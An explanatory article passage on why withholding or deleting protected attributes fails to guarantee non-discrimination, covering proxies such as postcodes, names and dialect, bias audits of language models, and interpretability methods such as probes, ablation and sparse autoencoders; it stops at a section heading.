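# Redundant encoding, proxy features and the certification of non-discrimination from model internals

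## From withholding an attribute to deleting it inside a network

Anti-discrimination law lists characteristics, called protected attributes, on which employers, lenders and landlords must not base a decision. In the United States, these include race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, though the list varies by statute, according to *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125.

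Organisations now leave many of these decisions, or the initial screening, to statistical models trained on records of past cases. If those cases contain unequal treatment, a model that fits them well will reproduce it. General-purpose language models raise the same concern. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) tested 29 of them on hiring decisions and found that being female or Black raised a candidate's chances, while being disabled lowered them.

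The oldest remedy is to withhold the protected attribute from the model. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, and *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense so long as its decision process does not explicitly use the attribute. A newer remedy applies to neural networks, which turn each input into long lists of numbers on the way to an answer. Researchers look for the part of those numbers that tracks race or sex and delete it while the model runs. Both remedies are appealing because a model that does not have the attribute seems unable to discriminate by it. An auditor might want to issue a certificate on that basis, which would guarantee, under stated assumptions, that some measure of discrimination stays below a bound.

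### Three measures of discrimination

A certificate of non-discrimination has to specify which measure of discrimination it uses. Here, A is the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1 for two groups, Y is the outcome the decision-maker wants to predict (such as whether a borrower repays), and Ŷ is the decision, with 1 for approval.

Demographic parity holds when both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate:

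P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The difference between the two rates is the usual measure of how far a model falls short of demographic parity. Checking it requires no record of who repaid, which is convenient but is also its main weakness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, provided the percentages match. Demographic parity also rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates.

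They proposed equalized odds instead, which compares like with like:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same chance of approval among people who would repay (equal true-positive rates) and among people who would default (equal false-positive rates). A perfect predictor always meets this requirement. However, the criterion depends on the recorded outcome, Y. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, Y records arrests rather than crimes, and police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Equalizing error rates measured against arrests does not correct for that unequal policing.

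The counterfactual test is to change only one person's protected attribute and see whether the decision changes. Studies of hiring models often do this by changing names. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes evaluations that use pairs of résumés differing only in a name or a pronoun.

The word "only" hides a choice, though. Kusner and colleagues change the attribute and also let everything that causally depends on it change, while they hold the person's other background factors, U, fixed. A predictor is counterfactually fair in their sense if, for a person with attribute a and other features x,

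P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every alternative value a′. The subscript A←a′ marks the decision this same person would have received with the attribute set to a′.

Their example is an insurer that sets premiums by car colour. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer's model never receives race, yet it overcharges members of that race. Changing only a person's recorded race has no effect on the premium, because the model has no race field, but the premium does change if the choice of car changes along with race. In a linear version, adding race to the inputs corrects the model, since the regression can then subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from race.

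### Where "redundant encoding" comes from

Car colour is a proxy here, meaning a feature or combination of features that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it in a decision. The data contain a redundant encoding when several features carry the same information about the attribute, so that removing one does not remove the information.

The objection to unawareness predates the current interest in neural networks. *Discrimination aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) studied rules that software extracts from databases of past decisions, and showed that removing every discriminatory attribute is not enough when somebody can bring in outside knowledge. The longer journal version, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini), works through an invented case of redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole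 neighbourhoods. The records omit race, but they show that 95% of people from one New York ZIP code are in the bad-credit class, and the census shows that 80% of people there are Black. Even if the 5% outside that class are all Black, they make up only 5/80, or 6.25%, of the ZIP code's Black residents, so at least 93.75% of its Black residents must be in the bad-credit class. This lower bound is about 3.7 times the citywide rate of 25%.

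The phrase "redundant encoding" appears in *Fairness Through Awareness*, by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in an appendix called a "catalog of evils". They describe discrimination based on redundant encoding as replacing an explicit test for group membership with a test that is equivalent in practice. They call it a successful attack on "fairness through blindness" and class redlining as a well-known form of it. In their example from online advertising, months of activity can reveal a person's sexual orientation even after someone deletes the profile fields that state it, and the advertiser need not know that the encoding exists. Hardt and colleagues later dismissed unawareness in a single sentence for the same reason, crediting the 2008 paper.

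Features that are each poor proxies for a person's group can together predict it well. The *Classification* chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, illustrates this with features whose averages differ only slightly between groups. Suppose each feature is normally distributed, with group averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. With n such independent features, the best guess at a person's group is right with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 54% for one feature, 84% for a hundred and 98% for four hundred.

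Withheld attributes leak from anonymised text in much the same way. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that simple word-frequency classifiers could predict gender well from German résumés generated by ChatGPT and Gemini, despite anonymisation and gender-neutral wording. Any names, dialect or other cues left in the text add to the leak.

US credit law requires unawareness in scoring models, as Stanford MSE 125 notes, and unawareness provably works in at least one case. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, distinguish an attribute such as race from its proxies, such as a name or the language a family speaks at home. If a proxy has no causal influence on the remaining features, leaving it out keeps it from affecting the decision. This guarantee covers only the proxies someone has identified, and it depends on a correct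 causal graph.

### A postcode example

Take two groups of equal size in a town where postcode matches group for 90% of people. Nine in ten members of group A live in the north and nine in ten members of group B live in the south. A lender has in the past approved 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and within each group the postcode made no difference. Someone now trains a model to predict approval from postcode alone. Northern applicants are 90% A and 10% B, so the best prediction for the north is

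0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 30% = 57%,

and for the south it is

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 30% = 33%.

The model's average prediction is 54.6% for group A and 35.4% for group B, a gap of 19 points, compared with 30 in the lender's past decisions. But a lender has to approve or reject each applicant, and *Classification* shows that predicting yes whenever the probability exceeds one half makes the fewest errors. Under this rule, the lender approves every applicant in the north and none in the south.

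| | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past approval rate | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| Average prediction from postcode | 54.6% | 35.4% | 19.2 |
| Approved from postcode, cut-off at 50% | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Approved from group itself, cut-off at 50% | 100% | 0% | 100 |

The proxy carries the group difference into the score, and the cut-off turns a moderate difference in score into an all-or-nothing difference in treatment. Withholding the group helped a little, as the last row shows. Equalized odds, with past approval standing in for Y, fails by the same 80 points. Postcode is unrelated to past approval within a group, so the true-positive and false-positive rates are both 90% for A and both 10% for B. The model still passes the narrow counterfactual test, because changing a person's group while keeping the address fixed never changes the decision.

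Withholding an attribute does not always make things worse. In a simulation from Stanford MSE 125, the gap between two groups' average predictions grows from 0.105 to 0.147 when the attribute is removed. But the second model also loses a direct measure of repayment ability, which makes withholding the attribute look worse than it is. A rough calculation from the simulation's equations puts the gap at about 0.04 if only the attribute is removed. Some gap remains, and its size depends on what else the model receives and where the cut-off falls.

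### The same idea inside a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a representation of the input, a vector that may be thousands of numbers long. In a language model, each layer computes one for every position in the text. Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of these vectors, so that moving a representation along one of them makes the output, for example, more feminine or more honest.

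Karvonen and Marks describe the standard way to find such a direction. Run the network on two sets of inputs that differ in the attribute, average the representations in each set, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the result is a vector u. Ablation removes from each representation h the part that lies along u:

h′ = h − (h · u) u.

The projection h · u measures how far h extends in the direction u. Ablation sets it to zero for everyone. A gentler edit sets it to the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. Karvonen and Marks chose this version because zeroing the projection left some models unable to give valid answers.

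To test whether a representation still contains an attribute, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation. High accuracy shows that the attribute is recoverable, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats a caution from earlier work that later layers may never use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers then confirm by intervening on the network. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the attribute is absent, since a different kind of probe might have succeeded.

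Bolukbasi and colleagues set the pattern for this work with *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). They worked on word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. They estimated a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", then zeroed the projection onto it of every word that is not gendered by definition. This left "nurse" equally far from "he" and "she". In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly male or female before the edit. They trained a classifier on the edited vectors of 1,000 of these words and tested it on the other 4,000. It recovered the original lean 88.9% of the time, against 98.3% with the unedited vectors. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so its neighbours still indicated its original gender lean, just as the postcode indicated group.

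Deleting an attribute from a finished network can work better than withholding it before training. A model trained without the group column is encouraged to use the postcode instead. A model trained with the group column may have learned to ignore the postcode, which in the loan example adds nothing once the group is known. Deleting the group from an ideal model of this kind gives every applicant the same score. Training the model further on the edited representations, however, can lead it to use the postcode again. There is also no guarantee that a language model ignores proxies in the first place, because its training texts are full of overlapping cues, and networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

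### The four-step inference

Karvonen and Marks describe the hope behind internal edits, which is that removing a model's ability to represent or process demographic attributes will stop bias at a more fundamental level than written instructions can. The argument for certifying non-discrimination on this basis has four steps.

1. **The direction captures the attribute.** The vector u is the network's encoding of race, for example, and not of something that happened to accompany race in the examples.
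2. **Removing the direction removes the information.** After the edit, nothing in the network still distinguishes the groups.
3. **Without the information there is no discrimination.** Decisions computed from the edited network satisfy whichever measure the certificate names.
4. **All this holds on the data met in use.** What the researcher checked on test examples stays true for the applicants and documents that the deployed system receives.

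Each step can fail. A direction estimated from limited examples may also contain factors that co-occur with the attribute, according to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026). The attribute can also remain recoverable after an edit. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) compared four ways of switching the gender in representations inside Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. Newly trained probes recovered the original gender with 78% accuracy before any edit and 63% to 99% afterwards, and three of the four methods made it easier to recover. Complete erasure would make approval rates equal across groups, because a decision computed only from numbers unrelated to the group is itself unrelated to the group, but it would not make error rates equal. Claims about directions are well defined only for a particular model, location, definition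 of the feature and dataset, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), so a result from one set of résumés may not hold for another.

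## How names, postcodes, colleges and dialect reveal group membership

A model that never receives a person's race or sex can still work it out if enough other details point the same way. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which in its odds form multiplies the starting odds by one likelihood ratio (LR) for each cue:

odds of group A given the cues = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ.

A cue's likelihood ratio is how common it is in group A divided by how common it is in group B. If the two groups are the same size, the starting odds are 1 to 1. Suppose five cues are each twice as common in group A and occur independently within each group. Someone who shows one of the cues belongs to group A with odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. For someone who shows all five, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1, or 97%. Deleting one cue leaves odds of 16 to 1, which is still 94%.

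| Cues left | Likelihood ratios multiplied | Probability of group A, equal groups | Probability of group A, if A is 10% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 97% | 78% |
| 4 | 16 | 94% | 64% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% | 47% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 18% |

An auditor who checks the cues one at a time will find nothing alarming, since no single cue gets past 67%.

The 97% applies only to people who show all five cues, who may be few. If each cue appears in 40% of group A and 20% of group B, about 1% of group A shows all five. Across everyone, the best guess from five such cues is right 70% of the time, compared with 60% from one. The multiplication also assumes the cues are independent within each group. Five cues that always occur together count as one, so the odds stay at 2 to 1, but deleting four of them removes no information.

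Regressions and network layers can combine these cues because they compute weighted sums. If each cue doubles the odds of group membership, it adds log 2 to the log-odds. The model doesn't need to estimate group membership separately. If it is trained to predict repayment, it gives each cue whatever weight improves the prediction, and some of that weight may reflect group membership. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, points out that such a system has no motive to discriminate. Because it is trained to predict, it will learn to use another proxy that works slightly less well if the law forbids the first.

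Language models also learn associations between names, places, ways of speaking and social groups from their training text, so they can apply these associations to a single résumé without seeing any past hiring decisions.

### First names

Researchers have studied names for longer than any other cue. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under distinctively White or Black names. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

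Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of job candidate profiles that differed only in the name, and asked whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released by OpenAI in 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. The other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. One model is weak evidence of what was typical in 2023, but the later results show that names still affect models' decisions, often in the opposite direction from human employers.

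However, a model's output can change when a name changes even if the model is not reacting to the group. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied four models that rank résumés by how well they match a job advertisement. When they replaced a name with one associated with another race or gender, résumés in the top five dropped out 46% of the time on average. Swapping names within the same group, adding typing errors and changing line breaks sometimes moved the rankings about as much.

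The format of the test also matters. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, presented identical applications for hiring, lending and medical triage under different names. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them had effects that rivalled those of race and gender.

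In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) tested the effect of removing an explicit gender field while keeping candidates' names. Twenty language models chose between a man and a woman for something desirable, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place. Each candidate had a document, a name and a gender field. Every pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped, so that differences in document quality could not favour either sex.

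The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. When Rozado deleted the gender field, this fell to 54.1%, so a little over a third of the preference for women disappeared. Rozado thinks the names probably account for the rest. When being chosen meant a bad outcome, such as a layoff or an eviction, the models picked the man 51.3% of the time.

The results for ethnicity were different. With an explicit ethnicity field, the models chose White candidates slightly less often than others, but this difference appeared only when Rozado pooled all the decisions. It disappeared when the field was removed, even though the names remained. One likely reason is that a first name usually reveals a person's sex, whereas people of different ethnic groups share many common names. The original gap was also so small that a somewhat weaker cue could have made it undetectable. In the gender experiment, the models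 chose the first-listed candidate 57.2% of the time, so being listed first helped about as much as being a woman.

### Postcodes and colleges

In the previous section's loan example, the postcode had no bearing on approval once the group was known. Real postcodes correlate with race, but Hellman notes that they also correlate with wealth and income, which help to predict repayment.

Squires and Chadwick (2006) found that home insurers asked Black callers for their neighbourhood's location significantly earlier in the conversation than they asked White callers, as Abdullah and Orji (2026) recount in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. The people answering the phone had apparently inferred race from the caller's voice. A model trained on records of such calls could pick up the same link between race and location.

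A college can be a much stronger cue than a postcode. Wellesley is a women's college, so an applicant with a Wellesley degree is almost certainly a woman. Karvonen and Marks used college affiliation as a cue to race in their hiring experiments.

### Dialect

Dialect is part of the wording itself, so it can't be removed by deleting a field. People respond to it quickly. In a 1999 experiment that Abdullah and Orji describe, one man phoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly White areas, he got far fewer appointments when he spoke African American or Chicano English than with standard American English.

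*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this design for language models. The researchers gave models texts in African American English and standard English and asked about the person who wrote each one, without mentioning race. In one setting, the paired texts had the same meaning. When matching occupations to speakers, the models associated jobs in general more with speakers of standard English. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports that the models also assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. In a hypothetical murder case, models chose the death penalty significantly more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English.

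Those models are now old. They included GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI*. At the time, training on human feedback made the models' explicit statements about African Americans more favourable but left their judgements of the dialect negative.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested names and dialect on the same 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes or no to questions about short texts, such as whether the person described was hireable. Black names raised the share of "yes" answers on hireability by 3.1 percentage points on average, and Arab names raised it by 7.6. Writing the same introduction in African American English lowered the share by 30.5 points. Each of these effects had the same direction in all 19 models.

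Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. A model that passes an obvious test, such as swapping "Emily" for "Lakisha", may still penalise African American English. The dialect figure for hireability comes from only 15 pairs of introductions, which Törnberg constructed using documented features of the dialect, so the effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary writing.

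*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used more natural material, pairing 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English versions written by annotators. Three models rated the tweets on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. When the models rated each tweet alone, most differences were small to moderate but unfavourable to African American English. The differences grew when the models saw both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Ranking job applicants is more like rating the two versions together than rating each one alone.

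They also tried to close the gap by training one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English one. The gap narrowed on some traits and widened on others, and the improvements were less reliable when the model compared tweets side by side.

Abdullah and Orji provide weaker evidence. They measured how likely ten openly available models were to produce housing-related adjectives, such as "reliable" or "shady", after a sentence. Negative adjectives were roughly 17% more likely after African American English than after standard English with the same meaning. The effect is small, and its mechanism is in question because dialect changed the scores only modestly more than a meaningless contrast did, such as liking red rather than blue.

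Part of the effect may come from unfamiliar text rather than from an inference about the speaker. In the same study, the varieties of English that the models found hardest to predict attracted the most negative adjectives. Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely, which does not look like a coherent stereotype. African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). If unfamiliarity causes part of the effect, that part need not depend on any internal representation of race, and deleting such a representation would not remove it.

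### Anonymised résumés and medical images

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether language models could infer ethnicity and gender from résumés without names. They wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. The 18 models they tested could infer both with high accuracy.

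They then removed the cues from the résumés in a fixed order: hobbies, volunteering, activities and finally languages. One model's score for identifying ethnicity, on a scale where 1 is perfect, stayed close to its initial 0.97 until they removed languages, when it fell to 0.13. This makes it look as though languages revealed ethnicity and a recruiter could fix the problem by deleting that one field.

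Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, noticed that the order of removal could not support that conclusion, because languages were removed last and the other cues were never tested without them. They built 620 Australian résumés that all listed English as the only language and varied only a section on community involvement, activities and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. With explicit cues they were always right, and with the faintest cues their success ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. The earlier experiment had the same problem as the five-cue calculation, where removing one cue changes little while another still carries the information.

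As with probes, showing that a model can recover an attribute does not show that it uses it, and the two studies disagree about whether this information affects hiring. Tan and colleagues found that models favoured résumés with cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on screening, and any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. When they forced models to choose between two résumés, the results looked like severe discrimination, but the pattern vanished once the models could declare a tie. Tan and colleagues allowed ties, so forced choice cannot explain their result. The two studies also used different résumés, countries and models.

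Medical images can also reveal group membership. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, trained standard image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays the classifiers scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Body-mass index, breast density and the distribution of disease could not explain the result. The classifiers also worked on images of different parts of the body and on heavily filtered images, so there was no obvious feature to remove.

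### Why deleting the cues is no general remedy

Many of these cues are also legitimate evidence. Hellman discusses a hypothetical life insurer that is barred from using genetic information but uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it indicates the disease, so the insurer loses no legitimate information by dropping it. A postcode, by contrast, would help a lender predict repayment even among people of the same race. Whether the lender should give up that accuracy depends partly on what counts as a proxy, and statistics alone are not enough to decide that.

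Résumés pose the same difficulty, because a detail that suggests group membership can also be relevant to the job. Speaking Mandarin may suggest an applicant's ethnicity, but it is also a qualification for a job with Mandarin-speaking clients. Volunteer work can reveal an applicant's religion and also show that they have managed a budget. Similarly, the pixels in an X-ray that reveal a patient's race may be ones a doctor needs to make a diagnosis.

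Deleting more from some résumés than from others can also introduce a new distortion. When Chen and Xiao removed the whole additional section from one of two otherwise identical résumés and made models choose between them, the models usually preferred the fuller one, whichever group it suggested.

Free text also contains cues that nobody can fully list in advance. For the German résumés in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, described earlier, the models worked from identical profiles with only the name changed. After the résumés were anonymised, classifiers still recovered the name's gender 82.5% of the time for ChatGPT and 87.7% for Gemini, though ethnicity stayed close to chance. The most consistent clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more for women. For men, ChatGPT tended to prefer the gendered equivalent and Gemini preferred *Profi*. A recruiter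 listing words to delete would probably leave out *Fachkraft*, because German writers often choose it to avoid indicating gender.

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool learned from the records of a mostly male workforce and marked down terms and experiences that were more common among women. The company abandoned the tool.

Software can search automatically for words that reveal group membership. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, trained résumé-scoring tools on data in which women had received artificially lower scores. One of their methods measures how much each word contributes to the score, removes words that seem to stand in for gender, and retrains the tool. Another trains the network to make gender harder to predict from its internal representations. They report that their framework prevented the tools from reproducing the bias.

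Unlike most employers, the researchers knew what an unbiased answer looked like, because the dataset included a second set of scores calculated from the candidates' competencies without regard to gender. An employer usually has only its own managers' judgements, and cannot tell from those which of the words that predict a high score describe ability and which merely indicate who used to get hired.

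## How a network spreads one attribute over many directions

The first step of the four-step inference assumes that the network encodes the attribute in a single direction, u. This is doubtful for a résumé, because cues such as a name, a college and a dialect reach the network as different words in different places, and the network need not merge them into one quantity.

### Features, directions and superposition

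Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture behind most of this work. A feature, in their sense, is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text mentions a nurse", and not a column in a dataset. Each feature has its own direction d, and the representation h adds these directions up, each multiplied by the strength x of its feature:

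h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + xₘdₘ.

If all the feature directions were at right angles to each other, a later layer could read one feature without picking up any other, and ablation could remove one without affecting the rest. But an n-dimensional space has room for only n such directions, and a language model has far more than n features to represent. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. In superposition, the network stores its extra features along these slightly overlapping directions.

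Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. When one is present, the others look slightly present too. This interference matters less when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. If two independent features each appear in 1% of inputs, they appear together in only one input in 10,000, and the network can filter out most of the faint false readings that occur when only one is present.

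Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. They caution that it is unclear how much of this carries over to large networks.

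According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), toy networks can give overlapping directions to features that rarely occur together, but they keep the directions of features that often occur together well separated. If large networks do the same, a group attribute is harder to delete, because cues to the same group, such as a name and a dialect, often occur together. The network would give these cues well-separated directions, so deleting one would leave the others almost intact.

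### Deleting one direction in three dimensions

Take a layer with only three dimensions and three features:

- u = (1, 0, 0) is the applicant's group, as inferred from the name;
- v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is experience of managing budgets;
- w = (0, 0, 1) is the applicant's group, as inferred from the college.

The cosine between u and v, which measures their overlap, is 0.6. Two applicants have the same experience. The first has a name and a college typical of group A, so the layer represents this applicant as u + v + w = (1.6, 0.8, 1). The second is from group B and has neither cue, so the representation is just v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Deleting u sets the first coordinate to zero for both.

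| What a later layer reads | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group from name (along u) | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Experience (along v) | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Group from college (along w) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before the edit, interference from the name made the first applicant look more experienced. The deletion removes that advantage, but it also weakens the legitimate feature, experience, by removing the part of v that lay along u. That part has length 0.6, the cosine between u and v, so the reading for experience falls to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 for both applicants. The deletion doesn't affect the copy of the group that came from the college, and a later layer can still use that copy to treat the two applicants differently.

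Real overlaps are probably much smaller. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial data in which the average feature's closest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.15. It estimates that a billion features would overlap to a similar degree in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Deleting one such direction would weaken the neighbour's reading by about 2%, so the surviving copy is the more serious problem. Deleting hundreds of directions at once can do far more damage.

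An auditor could easily miss the second copy. Averaging the differences between résumés that vary only in the name gives u, because the activation along w never changes. Comparing real applicants from the two groups would give a direction between u and w. Deleting that direction would still leave a trace of the attribute in the representation of any applicant who had only one of the two cues. The next section explains linear guardedness, the property that such a deletion does guarantee.

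### Directions, layers, positions and contexts

Researchers who call an attribute "distributed" may mean that it occupies many directions at one layer, appears at several layers, appears at several positions in the text, or has a direction that changes with the context. These call for different edits. Deleting fifty directions at layer 10 does not remove a copy that bypasses that layer, and an edit at every layer and position can still fail if researchers estimated the direction from a different kind of text.

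Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found that information about race was spread over many neurons, the individual units in a layer, in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They trained one set of probes on clinical notes that stated a patient's race and another on notes that only hinted at it through a language or a country of origin. They looked for neurons whose output pointed in the same direction as each probe.

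The two searches found partly different neurons. The neurons found using the explicit notes matched words such as "Asian" and "African", while those found using the hints matched places such as Haiti, Vietnam and Moscow. Moscow appears because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in the data, which shows that a direction for "White" can easily pick up a chance feature of the sample.

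Hu and colleagues then asked the models to infer race from the hints alone. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Reversing the neurons tied to explicit race words eliminated each model's most common error in the cases they tested, but reversing those tied to places and languages left some of it. The researchers suggest that other parts of the network compensate. The task favoured the race-word neurons because it asked for a race label. The researchers did not test a decision such as a diagnosis.

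*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, by Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), shows that layers and positions matter. The researchers asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, to describe invented patients, and 98% of its patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, were women. They then copied the activations for the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" onto the last token of the disease's name.

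Doubling the copied activations at layer 18 alone was enough to make every patient male. Copying activations affected race at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20, but no single layer changed race as reliably as layer 18 changed gender. Copying into several neighbouring layers at once worked better for race.

This method tests where someone can write an attribute into the network, and writing an attribute is easier than deleting it. A doubled signal at layer 18 may override other copies of gender. The experiments also show that the network can encode the attribute at words that do not name it. Activations from "prostate", in a prompt about prostate cancer, also made patients male. With a stronger signal, these activations changed the pronoun in 25 of 26 sentences about people such as nurses and secretaries.

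Information also moves between positions as it passes through the layers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a spelling task, Gemma-2-2B had already moved information about a word's first letter to the end of the prompt after layer 17. Edits at the word then had little effect. An edit at an applicant's name could likewise have little effect if the model has already moved the information elsewhere. The direction that encodes an attribute may also change between layers. Most studies extract a direction at one fixed layer, but *Representations in Motion* (2026) tracks how concept directions change from layer to layer.

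The clearest evidence that directions depend on context concerns truth rather than race. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. Steering (adding a vector to the activations to change the output) can also have very different effects at different points in the same conversation. The representation of general knowledge unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed the same.

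*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) finds that a concept's representations vary with context while the relations among them stay consistent. An auditor might be able to use that consistency, but would still need to know which context applied.

In *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compute a separate gender direction for each of 28 professions and blend these directions for other professions. They use separate directions because one gender dominates several professions in their data, so their choice is not in itself evidence that an image generator represents a female surgeon and a female teacher differently.

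### Splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo superposition. It converts a representation h into a long list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

z = σ(W h + b), ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c.

The function σ sets weak values to zero, and W, b and c are numbers learned in training. Each d is an entry in a dictionary that may have 16,000 or 131,000 entries for a layer with a few thousand dimensions. The SAE is trained to make ĥ close to h while using few entries. Ideally, each entry would then correspond to one concept, and an auditor could find the entries for race and set them to zero.

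One concept often splits into several entries. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found separate entries for words beginning with lowercase "l" and words beginning with uppercase "L". Gender might similarly split into entries for pronouns, first names and titles, and zeroing one would leave the others. Splitting is manageable because the pieces are usually easy to recognise.

Absorption is harder to notice. In the same study, one entry seemed to represent "starts with S", but it stayed at zero for the word "short". Another entry, which responded to "short", carried the first-letter information instead. When the researchers removed the first-letter direction from the "short" entry, it no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

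This happens because training rewards the SAE for using few entries. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" entry and leave the general entry at zero. It then rebuilds the representation perfectly with one entry instead of two. The researchers proved that this lowers the SAE's training loss when one feature always accompanies another. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and warned against relying on single entries to track bias.

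Protected attributes fit the same pattern. For graduates of Wellesley, the women's college, an SAE could include the "woman" direction in the college's entry and leave its "woman" entry at zero. Zeroing the "woman" entry would then change nothing for them. The college's entry would still encode their gender, but to an auditor it would look like an entry about a college.

### How far to trust a dictionary

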